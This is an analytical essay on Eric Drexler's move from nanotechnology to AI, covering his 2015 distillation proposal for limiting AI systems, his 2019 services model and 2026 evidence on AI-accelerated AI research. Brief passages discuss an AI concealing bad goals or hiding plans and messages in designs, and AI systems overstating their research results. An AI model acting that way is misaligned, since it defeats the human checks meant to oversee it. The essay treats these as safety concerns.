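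Those later titles come from Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016), notes of an interview on 1 September. Drexler and Marblestone, a researcher at MIT, had recently organised a workshop with two colleagues from Cambridge, with some funding from the US Department of Energy. The participants had discussed how to build a molecular 3D printer, a much more modest machine than a nanofactory. It would assemble itself in solution from biological molecules, and outside signals would move its working head one small step at a time. At each position the head could hold a building block of a few hundred atoms against a chosen site, or activate the site so that a block drifting in the liquid would bond there. The signals would determine what the printer made, rather than the shapes of the blocks.

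Most participants doubted that a first version would make anything useful, because chemists could probably make the same simple products by self-assembly. But they agreed that a working demonstration would itself attract a lot of interest. Drexler estimated that three to six research groups could develop an effective prototype in three to five years for $10 million to $20 million a year. That gives a total of $30 million to $100 million. Marblestone estimated about $50 million.

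Drexler was more pessimistic about the scanning-microscope method that Philip Moriarty and other physicists were using. He told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no promising route to APM that relied on it. He said the individual reactions were hard to get working and unreliable even then, and a single mistake could ruin the object because the steps are irreversible. The sceptics had similar doubts. By 2016 Drexler's hopes for the near future depended on the soft, biological route he had started with in 1981.

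Drexler also worked on the origin of life and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations. Sandberg's report has a photograph of him doing so over tea in February 2016. He published on the subject with Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord in 2018, and with other colleagues in 2021.

### The services report and its aftermath

Drexler must have started drafting his main AI report around the time of the printer workshop, because he said at a London conference in 2018 that he had been working for two years on a collection of documents that the institute would soon publish. The talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), has the same main title as the later report. In it, he mentioned giving similar presentations at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, at the institute, and to rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area. At DeepMind, in the autumn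 of 2017, the company's co-founder Shane Legg joined the discussion. Drexler was therefore testing his argument on AI developers well over a year before he published it in full.

The documents then ran to about 30,000 words. Drexler had arranged them so that a reader could skim short top-level statements and go deeper only where one seemed doubtful. He also said the word "philosophy" on his business card had surprised him, since it seemed to make him officially a philosopher.

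The Future of Humanity Institute published the collection in 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. In it, Drexler describes general AI as a growing set of services that perform tasks, including developing new services. An undated Effective Altruism profile, *Eric Drexler*, lists him as Senior Research Fellow for the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, so at some point he held a post at the institute specifically about AI.

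The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include a third AI report by Drexler, *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021). QNRs, or quasilinguistic neural representations, are a proposed format for AI systems to store and exchange knowledge. They would be structured like language, but in place of words they would use lists of numbers that a neural network can process.

The Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money or hiring in 2020, and Sandberg writes that many of its researchers eventually left as a result. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

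Drexler still lives in Oxford. In May 2026, *About the Author*, a page of his newsletter AI Prospects, still described him as a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American policy research organisation RAND. He works there on the geopolitical effects of advanced AI and other technologies. He also advises the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a team at the institute and left the university in 2021. Forethought lists him as a research affiliate.

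These posts are mainly, but not entirely, about AI. In 2026, GovAI's staff page *Eric Drexler* still described his current work as research and advice on both AI and molecular nanotechnology.

### How old his interest in AI is

By his own account, Drexler was concerned about AI long before he came to Oxford. In a historical note to the 2015 report, he wrote that his concerns about AI risk went back to about 1977, when he began to study advanced molecular technologies, and that they centred on how to govern AI in the long term.

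He also recalled a conversation with Marvin Minsky in about 1990, when Minsky was chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky pointed out that for a baby, learning a language is a step towards getting a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might set out to convert the universe's resources into computers. Around that time Drexler described to him some strategies for managing AI systems that nobody could trust, and Minsky told him to write them up. "Procrastination ensued," Drexler added, and in the 2018 talk he said the delay had lasted decades.

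Both memories come from long after the events, so it helps to compare them with what Drexler published at the time. His 1981 paper does not confirm that he was worried about AI in 1977, although a short paper on molecular engineering would have been an unlikely place to mention it. The evidence is much better for the mid-1980s. *Engines of Creation* (1986) has a chapter on thinking machines, and elsewhere in the book Drexler treats them, together with replicating assemblers, as a threat to human life. He was therefore writing about dangers from AI at least 28 years before his talk at the institute.

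The conversation with Minsky is harder to check because, by Drexler's own account, he did not write up the ideas at the time. The chess example is very close to Bostrom's argument about agents and resources. Minsky may well have made the point in 1990, but Drexler wrote down the memory after reading *Superintelligence*, which could have influenced which parts of the conversation he remembered and how he described them. The note is fair evidence that Drexler and Minsky discussed the control of AI, but weaker evidence that Drexler had already worked out the 2015 proposal. He claims only that the new ideas grew out of the older strategies.

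Drexler's interest in strategy also predated his time at Oxford. In *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, written for a 1998 Foresight conference, he argued that decisions about matters such as health care and climate change depend on assumptions about what future technology will be able to do. He thought that people often reached those assumptions by extending current trends or by taking for granted that little would change. The abstract focuses on molecular manufacturing, but he raises a similar concern in his later work on AI.

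Drexler lectured and wrote about nanotechnology between 2011 and 2014, and from 2015 he produced three AI reports for the institute. "Turn" is therefore a reasonable word for the change in his publications and posts, but AI was not new to him, and he did not drop nanotechnology to work on it.

### Why he moved

His colleagues' influence is the easiest to document. By his own account, Drexler had left his ideas on AI safety unwritten for about 25 years, and he wrote some of them up within five months of Sandberg's suggestion. He also worked across the hall from Bostrom, as he mentioned in 2018, and AI had become a main subject of research at their institute. He would probably have written less about AI, or written about it later, if he had spent those years in a chemistry department.

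*Superintelligence* shaped Drexler's first report, in 2015, by giving him a specific problem to work on. In the report he called the book the broadest and deepest treatment of the challenges to date, and he offered his own proposal as an interim measure until someone found a full solution. It is less clear whether the book also persuaded him to spend more of his time on AI, since he says he had been concerned about the subject for decades.

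Progress in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had more influence on the later work. In the 2018 talk, Drexler explained that people used to know so little about what advanced AI would look like that they reasoned from humans, the only intelligent systems they had, and so imagined an agent pursuing goals. By 2018 they could look at how developers built AI systems and what those systems did. One of his examples was software that designed neural networks better than human experts could. This progress explains why he thought the old picture needed revising, but it cannot be the whole reason for his move, because his first AI talk, in 2014, drew on much older ideas.

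The poor reception of APM may have contributed to Drexler's move to AI. He told Beckstead in October 2014 that any major effort on APM policy would be premature until more people accepted that the technology was feasible. For someone who wanted to work on strategy, that left little to do in his own field. He came closest to linking the two subjects in 2018, when he said that for years one could discuss nanotechnology but not advanced AI, but that now "you can talk about advanced AI, but not about advanced nanotechnology."

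In that remark, Drexler was describing what other people were willing to discuss, and he did not say that this was why he changed subjects. The timing also does not fit well with frustration as the only explanation. After the 2016 workshop, he and Marblestone thought that a molecular printer was easier to build and fund than it had seemed before, and in the same year he was starting work on his longest AI report. The stalled reception probably made AI more attractive to him, but that is an inference.

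Money may also have contributed to Drexler's move into AI. Sandberg writes that the institute's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, and Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The grant for the programme that had first hosted Drexler ended in 2015, the year of his first AI report. An AI post would have offered him more security than a nanotechnology project with no sponsor, but neither Drexler nor Sandberg says that this influenced him.

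Drexler's remarks to Open Philanthropy in January 2015 suggest that he may also have turned to AI because making it safe posed more unsolved technical problems than nanotechnology, which he had spent thirty years describing. He believed that the safety of nanofactories was mostly a matter for institutions, because the machines themselves would do nothing unexpected. He could not assume the same about AI, and his first report deals with systems whose workings are opaque even to their makers.

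## Automated engineering, from Engines of Creation to AI research automation

The chapter "Thinking Machines" in *Engines of Creation* directly follows Drexler's account of what assemblers could make. Much of it concerns machines that could do an engineer's work. Drexler distinguishes technical AI, which would deal with the physical world, from social AI, which would deal with people. He expected technical AI to lead to automated engineering and scientific research, and social AI to lead to machines that pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince someone through typed conversation that it is human.

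### Technical AI in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler thought that social AI would be useful but that technical AI would do more to speed up technology and might be easier to build. A machine that passes the Turing test needs knowledge and intelligence and must also imitate those of a human, while an engineering system only has to produce designs that work. He wrote that some AI systems would have few of the traits of an educated person and would serve only as "engines of design".

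Developers did the two in the opposite order. By 2023 chatbots were holding fluent conversations with millions of people, some years before AI systems could carry out long engineering projects with little help. The technical skill also grew out of the imitation, because the models that now write software first learned to predict text people had written. Drexler was right that a machine can do engineering without a human personality, but so far the most successful way to build such a machine has been to train it on an enormous amount of human writing.

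His examples in 1986 were modest. Some engineers used computers only as drawing boards, while others used them to calculate how a part would respond to heat or stress. A few programs could already generate designs. "Silicon compilers", for instance, turned a description of what a chip should do into a detailed layout, which had once taken designers months. Drexler also described EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb and could apply them to improve the rules themselves. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won a national space-war game tournament in the early 1980s.

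These examples reflect a view of design that runs through the whole book. Drexler held that engineers work by variation and selection, much as evolution does. They produce candidates, test them and keep the better ones. A computer can do this too, and test far more candidates than a person could. He used the same reasoning against the objection that people are not clever enough to build an intelligent machine. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so engineers might not need a full theory of the mind either.

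Automated engineering mattered so much to Drexler partly because he expected engineers to design molecular machines before they could build them. They would use software to draw up and simulate these machines while assemblers were still years away, and finished designs would be waiting when the first assembler worked. Assemblers would then build much better computers, on which an engineering system might think about a million times faster than a person. This is the closest *Engines* comes to an argument for the sudden change that Robin Hanson later accused Drexler of assuming. The argument depends on the designs working with little testing, which Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty doubted.

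### AI research as a list of tasks

In the 2019 report, Drexler applied the idea of automation to AI research. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that repeating this process would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom and others had usually pictured this as a single agent rewriting itself. Drexler accepted that the explosion could happen but argued that it didn't require such an agent.

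Drexler argues that if advances in AI let people gradually automate and speed up every kind of human task, they will also speed up all of AI research, because the parts that people still do are human tasks. The resulting tools help make better tools, so progress accelerates. He calls this process "asymptotically recursive", meaning that it can come ever closer to full automation without a specific moment when people stop being involved.

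The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on its first premise. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever do every human task can reject the conclusion too. The argument is stronger against Drexler's intended readers, who already expected superintelligence and therefore had to accept the premise. If AI can do every human task, it can do each part of AI research, and it will probably start with the easier parts long before any one system can do them all.

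Drexler supported this with recently published machine-learning research. He cited the network-designing software from his 2018 talk, a program that had found better rules for adjusting a network during training, and others that chose the settings for a training run. People still decided what each program would search through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he thought partial automation could still speed up research greatly by letting researchers try out and combine their ideas much faster.

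Drexler thinks AI research also divides easily into separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a system that can do everything, so automated research could produce a self-transforming agent but wouldn't need one. In chapter 11 he adds that if developers did find a powerful mechanism for self-improvement, they would first get faster research from it, and they could use it without putting it inside an agent.

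He also denied that containing self-improvement within one system makes it simpler. A boundary around a system does not reduce the complexity inside it, and a system that must act on its own in the world takes more work to build. This is a good reply to the idea that a self-improving agent is an obvious shortcut. It is less convincing about efficiency, since a single system that understands a whole project might waste less effort than many separate tools that someone has to coordinate.

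Drexler presents it as a strength of his 2019 model that it needs no assumptions about the pace or order in which tasks become automated. But the model therefore gives little indication of speed, which exposes him to Hanson's objection to *Nanosystems*, that showing what is possible tells people almost nothing about when it will happen. Bostrom's formula from *Superintelligence*, in which progress equals effort divided by difficulty, applies to a company full of tools as well as to a single machine. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, automation may only keep progress from slowing down.

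### What Drexler kept and what he changed

Two ideas are nearly the same in both books. Drexler treated design as a search that machines can carry out. His example in the first book was silicon compilers that produced chip layouts, and in the second it was software that searched for neural networks. He also separated technical skill from anything like a human mind. The technical AI he described in 1986 did not have to pass for a person, and the research tools he described in 2019 did not need their own goals or an interest in their own survival.

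The resemblance is closest in chapter 26 of the 2019 report, which uses engineering design as its main example of planning. Drexler breaks a design project into separate subtasks, none of which needs an agent, and treats human supervision as adding value to the result. An engineer using computer-aided design in 1986 would have recognised most of this. When he sets out the research argument in his first chapter, Drexler cites Good, Bostrom and recent machine-learning papers but does not mention *Engines*. Still, the two accounts share so much that it is fairly safe to infer he carried the idea over from his earlier work.

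The biggest change from *Engines* to the 2019 argument is that automated engineering now produces AI rather than mostly physical machines. *Engines* already hinted at a feedback loop, since silicon compilers helped design the chips on which later software would run, but most of the speed was to come from million-fold faster computers built by assemblers. The 2019 argument does not depend on assemblers or nanofactories.

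Designing ahead was also much less useful in the new subject. Drexler could calculate the stiffness of a molecular rod that nobody could make, because the laws that govern it are known. No comparable theory lets researchers predict what a large neural network will be able to do, so they have to train and test it, which takes expensive computers and a lot of time. Automated AI research therefore depends on experiments, unlike the exploratory engineering of *Nanosystems*.

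### How much the slow tasks matter

Suppose AI systems take over 80 per cent of the work in a research project and do it ten times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. (This example and its figures are not Drexler's.) If the project used to take one year, the human part still takes 0.2 years and the automated part now takes 0.08. The whole project now takes 0.28 years, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

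Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel computers in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the work automated | Overall speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
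| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A company that has automated half its research gains almost nothing from making its tools faster, and has to automate more of the work to speed up further. The last few tasks matter most, because going from 90 to 99 per cent automation raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. Progress could therefore look unimpressive for years and then accelerate sharply as the last human tasks disappear. The calculation can support either scepticism about an intelligence explosion or belief in one, depending on how long those tasks take to automate.

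### *The Bypass Principle*

Drexler answered the sceptics in *The Bypass Principle* (2025), an article in his newsletter. He accepted that human tasks are complicated and that organisations are slow to change. But he argued that people underestimate how quickly AI will change things because they see existing obstacles more easily than ways around them.

The simplest way around an obstacle is to divide the job differently. For example, AI systems could take over more and more of the coding, testing and debugging without replacing programmers. Drexler wrote that automating 90 per cent of a production system "could leverage human effort by an order of magnitude", and that attention to the other 10 per cent would be a distraction. He had made the same criticism in 2019 of people who considered only full automation.

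The figure of ten is correct for labour, because if people do only a tenth of the work on each product, the same staff can in principle make ten times as many. But a single project won't finish ten times faster unless the automated part is instantaneous. This difference matters a great deal in AI research, where researchers often use one result to choose what to try next, though it may hardly matter for a factory that makes many similar things.

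Drexler's stronger point is that organisations can change the process itself. Programmers and users now consult at length about what software should do. He imagines AI systems talking to every user at once, proposing options and checking that the users' requests are consistent. In the illustration above, a change like this might cut the slow part from 0.2 to 0.1, which would make the project about 5.6 times faster instead of 3.6. If an organisation refuses to change, Drexler expects new competitors to replace it, because customers care about what a supplier delivers, not how it works internally.

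This does answer Amdahl's law, which takes the list of tasks as fixed. It is less helpful as a forecast, because it doesn't identify which obstacles can be bypassed, and any obstacle that persists can be counted as one that nobody has bypassed yet. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his recent writing, makes the more modest claim that where there seems to be a hard bottleneck, the path to big impacts "might just bypass it". That version is hard to dispute, and it is a useful warning to forecasters who stop at the first obstacle.

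The article's evidence about research is thin. Drexler cites a Los Alamos study in which scientists used OpenAI's o1 model for several days on problems in fields such as fusion energy and materials. They reported "good to excellent" productivity gains, but people are often poor judges of how much time a tool has saved them. He also mentions AI-aided protein design, which has removed an old obstacle to making precise molecular devices. He thanks the AI model Claude Sonnet for helping him brainstorm, organise and edit the article.

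Physical experiments seem harder to bypass. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This is a difficulty for the automated engineering of *Engines*, because Drexler already had plenty of designs, and Moriarty and the American review panel had asked for more experiments on molecular machines. AI research has an advantage because its experiments run on computers, but computing power is also limited, and training a large model can take months. Researchers can test ideas on smaller models first, although what works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

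By January 2025 Drexler thought the loop he had described in 2019 had started. In *The Bypass Principle* he wrote that AI had begun to drive "a long-anticipated loop of AI-driven AI progress". He pointed to AI systems that wrote code for other AI systems or generated data to train them, and to new methods that let models learn from their own attempts to solve problems.

### AI research at the companies in 2026

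Experts still disagree about what such a loop means. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on the findings of a workshop, describes two views. Some observers think the growing use of AI in research is leading to full automation and possibly a rapid rise in capabilities, while others see only a mundane extension of existing software. Drexler combines parts of both views, since he thinks the rapid rise would happen through the mundane tools.

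The automation of AI research has largely taken the form Drexler described. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help researchers at Google DeepMind design network architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the systems' successors. At least two of these tasks, designing networks and tuning settings, were among Drexler's examples in 2019. The company as a whole improves its models, and no single program rewrites itself. His account fits less well with the report in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. Drexler had said that agents would be products of AI research, not parts of it.

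The evidence on speed is mixed, even within one company. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but it also found that AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved.

This is what one would expect from Amdahl's law. Writing code is only part of AI research, so a company can automate most of its coding and gain little overall if its researchers then wait for experiments to finish or for someone to review the changes. The amount of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of research automation.

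About six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the recent Gemini models and in how quickly they came out. As Faisal notes, Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu did not say that the loop runs by itself.

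Both statements can be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old rate of progress. The pace may also have changed after Google finished the October assessment. But Kavukcuoglu was explaining a successful run of products to a newspaper, while the report was an attempt to measure the overall rate of research. The report therefore deserves more weight on the question of speed, and it doesn't support Drexler's argument for acceleration.

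The best evidence in his favour comes from another company, Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI had sped up research there. The team examined data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

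If so, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. In the illustrative table, a company would get the same speedup by making half of its research ten times faster. The comparison is rough, because how fast models improve is not the same as how fast research goes, but it suggests that the effect is large and still far from an explosion.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main steps. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, which are probably the easiest to automate.

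METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That infers a lot from a short period. METR attributed more of the acceleration in late 2025 to causes other than AI, so its finding about AI's share covers less than a year. The tasks that take longest to automate will also increasingly affect the total, even if they are hard to notice now.

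The invention of new methods may be one of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked leading models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently published. The models had never seen the human paper, which described a way for an AI system to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gains. These are early results from a single technique, but they are consistent with Drexler's caution in 2019 that the deeper innovations would depend on human insight for some time.

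OpenAI has also begun to publish measurements. *Research acceleration* (2026) separately tracks the use of coding agents, the code and experiments that result, and the capabilities of OpenAI's models. It describes the agents' performance as uneven. Such measurements could eventually establish how much of the extra activity leads to better AI, which neither Drexler's argument nor the share of code written by AI can do.

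They also bear on a part of his argument that isn't about speed. In chapter 24 of the 2019 report, Drexler says that people can monitor fast AI research without slowing it down. Basic research only produces better components, such as algorithms and training methods, so he thought it could be safe with little human guidance. People would concentrate on the applications built from those components. But someone still has to check that a new component works as reported. Owen and Bye's article is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and if AI systems overstate their research results, people will have to check the research as well as the products. That checking is the kind of slow human work that limits the whole process, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to cut it.

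## Machines limited to set tasks, from restricted nanofactories to the 2015 AI report

Long before he wrote about automated AI research, Drexler considered how people could limit a powerful machine to the job they wanted done. In *Engines of Creation*, he worried that the descendants of a free-floating, self-copying assembler might outcompete living things, a danger he called grey goo. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

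### Grey goo and why he regretted it

Drexler used the name "grey goo" to mean that replicators could be superior competitors and still be less interesting than crabgrass. It had little to do with their colour or texture. He gave the idea only two paragraphs and a note, but the magazine *Omni* took it up in November 1986, and for many people it became the main thing they knew about his work.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that he had sketched a worst case because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology, such as cures for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of the technology, or scientists to deny his original proposals to distance their own research from them. Given another chance, he would still have discussed the risks, but under a duller name, such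 as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have described factories sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer.

He wrote the article to publicise "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published that year in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, because systems without them are simpler and more efficient. Nobody would therefore have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires.

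By 2015 Drexler was telling Open Philanthropy that grey goo had nothing to do with factory-style machinery. This slightly overstates the difference, because by his own estimates a factory could make the parts for another factory about as fast as an assembler could copy itself. The factory is safer because it stays where people put it and depends on them for feedstock, power and cooling.

The 2004 argument gives good reason to doubt that runaway replication would start by accident, since an engineer trying to build something simpler is unlikely to make a self-sufficient replicator by mistake. It gives less reason to doubt that someone who wanted to cause destruction and did not care about efficiency would build one. Drexler conceded that no physical law forbids runaway replication. He thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology amid economic and military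 competition.

### Restricted nanofactories

*Engines of Creation* contained a partial answer to deliberate misuse, the "limited assembler", which would make only certain products and could not copy itself. Drexler and two co-authors developed this into a regulatory scheme in their 1991 book for general readers, in a chapter now online as the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*. Inspectors would approve a product, and special-purpose machines would then make it so cheaply that few people would want to break the rules to get it.

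Researchers with untested designs would work through microscopic sealed laboratories. Inside, they could build anything they liked, even something meant to be dangerous, but only information could leave. A wall one centimetre thick around a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across is, in proportion, like a wall several kilometres thick around a person. The weakness is that a researcher could take the design of a weapon out of the laboratory and build it on any unrestricted assembler. Drexler and his co-authors assumed that somebody would eventually escape the rules, and they wanted regulation mainly to give people time to develop defences.

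By Drexler's January 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, the limited assembler had become the "restricted" nanofactory. He said the most effective way to prevent dangerous products was to build factories that could make only a narrow range of things, and perhaps to widen that range carefully over time. Converting a well-designed restricted factory to make weapons would be very hard without tools as capable as a general-purpose nanofactory, and anyone who had such tools would hardly need to convert one. Because the limit would lie in the machinery, a user could not make a factory handle a molecule it had no mechanism for by loading a different file.

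This is why Drexler called safety mainly an institutional problem. A dangerous product would always be intentional, so governments would have to ensure that everyone built the restricted kind. They could probably control access to existing nanofactories much as they control nuclear weapons, but he knew of no effective policy for stopping a country or group from developing its own.

### Distilling a learner

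AI posed a harder problem, because engineers cannot tell from the parts of a large AI system what it knows or can do. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, published three months after the conversation, Drexler assumed that commercial and other pressures would lead people to use such systems before anyone had fully solved the risks. He therefore looked for safety measures that didn't require understanding a system's internals. His main idea was to control what information goes into the system.

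The minimum description length (MDL) of an object is the length of the shortest specification that would let someone reproduce it. A million digits that repeat "01" have a very short description, but a million random digits usually have none much shorter than the digits themselves. Statisticians use MDL to choose between theories, preferring the theory *H* of some data *D* that minimises *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*), the length of the theory's description plus the length of the data's description once the theory is known. Drexler applied the idea to AI systems, seeking the one with the shortest specification among all those that pass a given set of tests.

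To find it, he assumed an operation called Improve, in which one AI system (the base) rewrites another (the object) to score better on some measure. In his notation, the simplest case is Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter-AI. He got three uses from this operation by changing the measure.

| What the base AI rewrites | What counts as an improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
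| Another AI system | Better performance on a range of tasks | A smarter AI |
| Another AI system | Smaller size, with adequate performance on the tasks | A smaller AI |
| The base AI's own design | The shortest description of a system that can still learn to pass the tests | A compact general learner |

The important detail in the third case is that the tests come after a course of teaching. A system that starts with no chemistry can pass a chemistry test if it learns well, and storing the chemistry from the start would only make its description longer. Compression should therefore remove the knowledge and keep the ability to learn. (AI researchers now usually use "distillation" for training a small model to imitate a large one, which passes on the large model's knowledge. Drexler meant nearly the opposite.)

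His model for such a learner was an infant, who can learn any language but knows no words. Vocabulary takes up a lot of space, is easy to teach and is impossible to guess. Without specific information, a system could not tell whether to expect Chinese, English or Klingon. Drexler thought the same was true of most of biology, which depends on historical accidents, and of chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. The learner would have to keep, at least implicitly, knowledge of subjects such as mathematics, logic and statistics.

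Drexler expected compression to remove dangerous plans too, since a specific plan for acting in the world needs a lot of information about the world. An AI system might try to hide a plan inside a structure it needs for its tasks. He replied that the compressing system could replace the whole structure with a new, simpler one that does the same job, without having to understand the old one.

Compression excludes plans more reliably than goals. A plan to take over a laboratory is long, but a drive to acquire resources could take up very little space, and a system with that drive could work out the plan later, when it knew enough. The proposal also depends on which AI does the compressing. Drexler assumed that AI would become able to improve AI before it became a dangerous agent, or that developers could return to an early, harmless version and repeat the work along a different path. If the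 base AI already had bad goals and could conceal them, people would be relying on it to build the system meant to protect them.

### From one learner to many specialists

Trainers would first expand the compact learner with general lessons in how to learn. They would then make copies and teach each one a single field from material that people had checked, a practice Drexler called knowledge metering. One copy might learn to prove theorems, and others to design computers or hypersonic aircraft. The copy designing aircraft would need to know about structures, heat and aerodynamics, but not politics or human language.

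After the teaching, a second round of compression could remove whatever the specialist did not need for its job. That could include the ability to learn, which would leave its content fixed. Developers could also start every task from the same saved state, so that the system carried nothing over between tasks. The system would receive tasks and return answers in a formal notation, such as equations or physical specifications. Drexler compared these input and output channels to the interfaces of software services, an idea he expanded into a general model of AI in 2019.

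A theorem prover or an aerodynamics expert is of limited use alone, so the last step is to combine specialists. Drexler pointed to engineering teams, market economies, large software systems and the separate visual and motor areas of the brain as evidence that narrow parts can together produce broad ability. He also saw that combining them was the main danger of the approach, because people could build a risky system from safe components.

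### How an engineering request would pass through the system

Drexler worked out the combination in most detail for engineering, in an appendix. He did not follow a particular request through it, but a user might, for example, want a cooling duct for a very fast aircraft.

The user talks and draws with a "chat-and-sketch bot" with knowledge of the user's language and preferences and the terms of the field. The bot produces labelled diagrams and a table of requirements, such as maximum weight and temperature. A specification generator turns these into a formal physical description of the task. If the duct cannot be both as light and as cool as the user asked, the generator flags the conflict, and an explanation generator translates it into a form the bot can show. The user might then accept a heavier duct.

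The next steps involve no human language. Design generators propose ducts, starting from similar ones in a catalogue where they can. Evaluators score each proposal against the requirements and send it to a separate service that simulates how air and heat would move through it. The generators revise the better candidates and the cycle repeats. When a design is good enough, the explanation generator and the bot present it to the user. If it is also new, a curator files it in the catalogue for later jobs.

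| Part | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch bot | The user's language and preferences, and the terms of the field | Any role in solving the engineering problem |
| Specification and explanation generators | How to translate between diagrams and physical descriptions | Free conversation with the user |
| Design generators | How to produce candidate designs, and access to earlier ones | Human language, and who wants the duct or why |
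| Evaluators and simulation service | The relevant physics and the scoring rules | The user's wider purposes |
| Curator | How to judge and index designs | Records of users or their conversations |

Drexler states some of these limits outright, including that the user-facing part does no engineering. The others can be inferred from what each part receives.

The catalogue gives the system a memory even if every specialist starts each job afresh. Drexler likened it to a growing list of if-then rules for design, and thought it safer than open-ended learning because it holds only engineering knowledge. He wanted the curator to store designs in a standard, compressed form, mainly because such designs hold less information and are easier to search and reuse. This would also leave little room for anyone, including the AI, to hide a message in a design.

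Keeping outside knowledge away from the specialists may be harder than the diagram suggests. Drexler wanted an aircraft designer that knew no geophysics, but the specification of a high-speed duct includes the density and temperature of the air, which reveal something about the planet. He acknowledged that tasks in some fields carry significant information about apparently unrelated parts of the world.

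### Whether knowledge and learning come apart

In 2015 Drexler argued that machine learning already separated the learner from its knowledge. The learner was a quite brief specification of a deep-learning system. Training the system on gigabytes of data produced the knowledge, in the form of megabytes of numbers that nobody could read.

Large language models fit this description less well. The code for an untrained network is short, but the network learns very slowly. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Much of its ability to learn is therefore stored in the same parameters as its knowledge.

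Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much earlier training helps. They trained small models on chess games but gave them no practice in predicting replies to check. When later given that practice, the models reached a set standard with less than 1 per cent of the data that an untrained model of the same size needed, or 3 to 8 per cent counting the steps used to restart training. The models learned quickly mostly because they already knew the rest of chess.

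Drexler had allowed for this, writing that distillation could separate knowledge from learning even after they had become entangled, but he was relying on a superintelligent system to do it, and nobody can test that yet. Some recent research achieves a partial separation without such a system. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that does well on mathematics benchmarks without memorising facts as broadly as models trained on trillions of words typically do. In *Co-LMLM* (2026), researchers move facts from a language model into a separate index during training, and the model learns when to look something up. Both models can still use a human language, though, which Drexler's learner could not.

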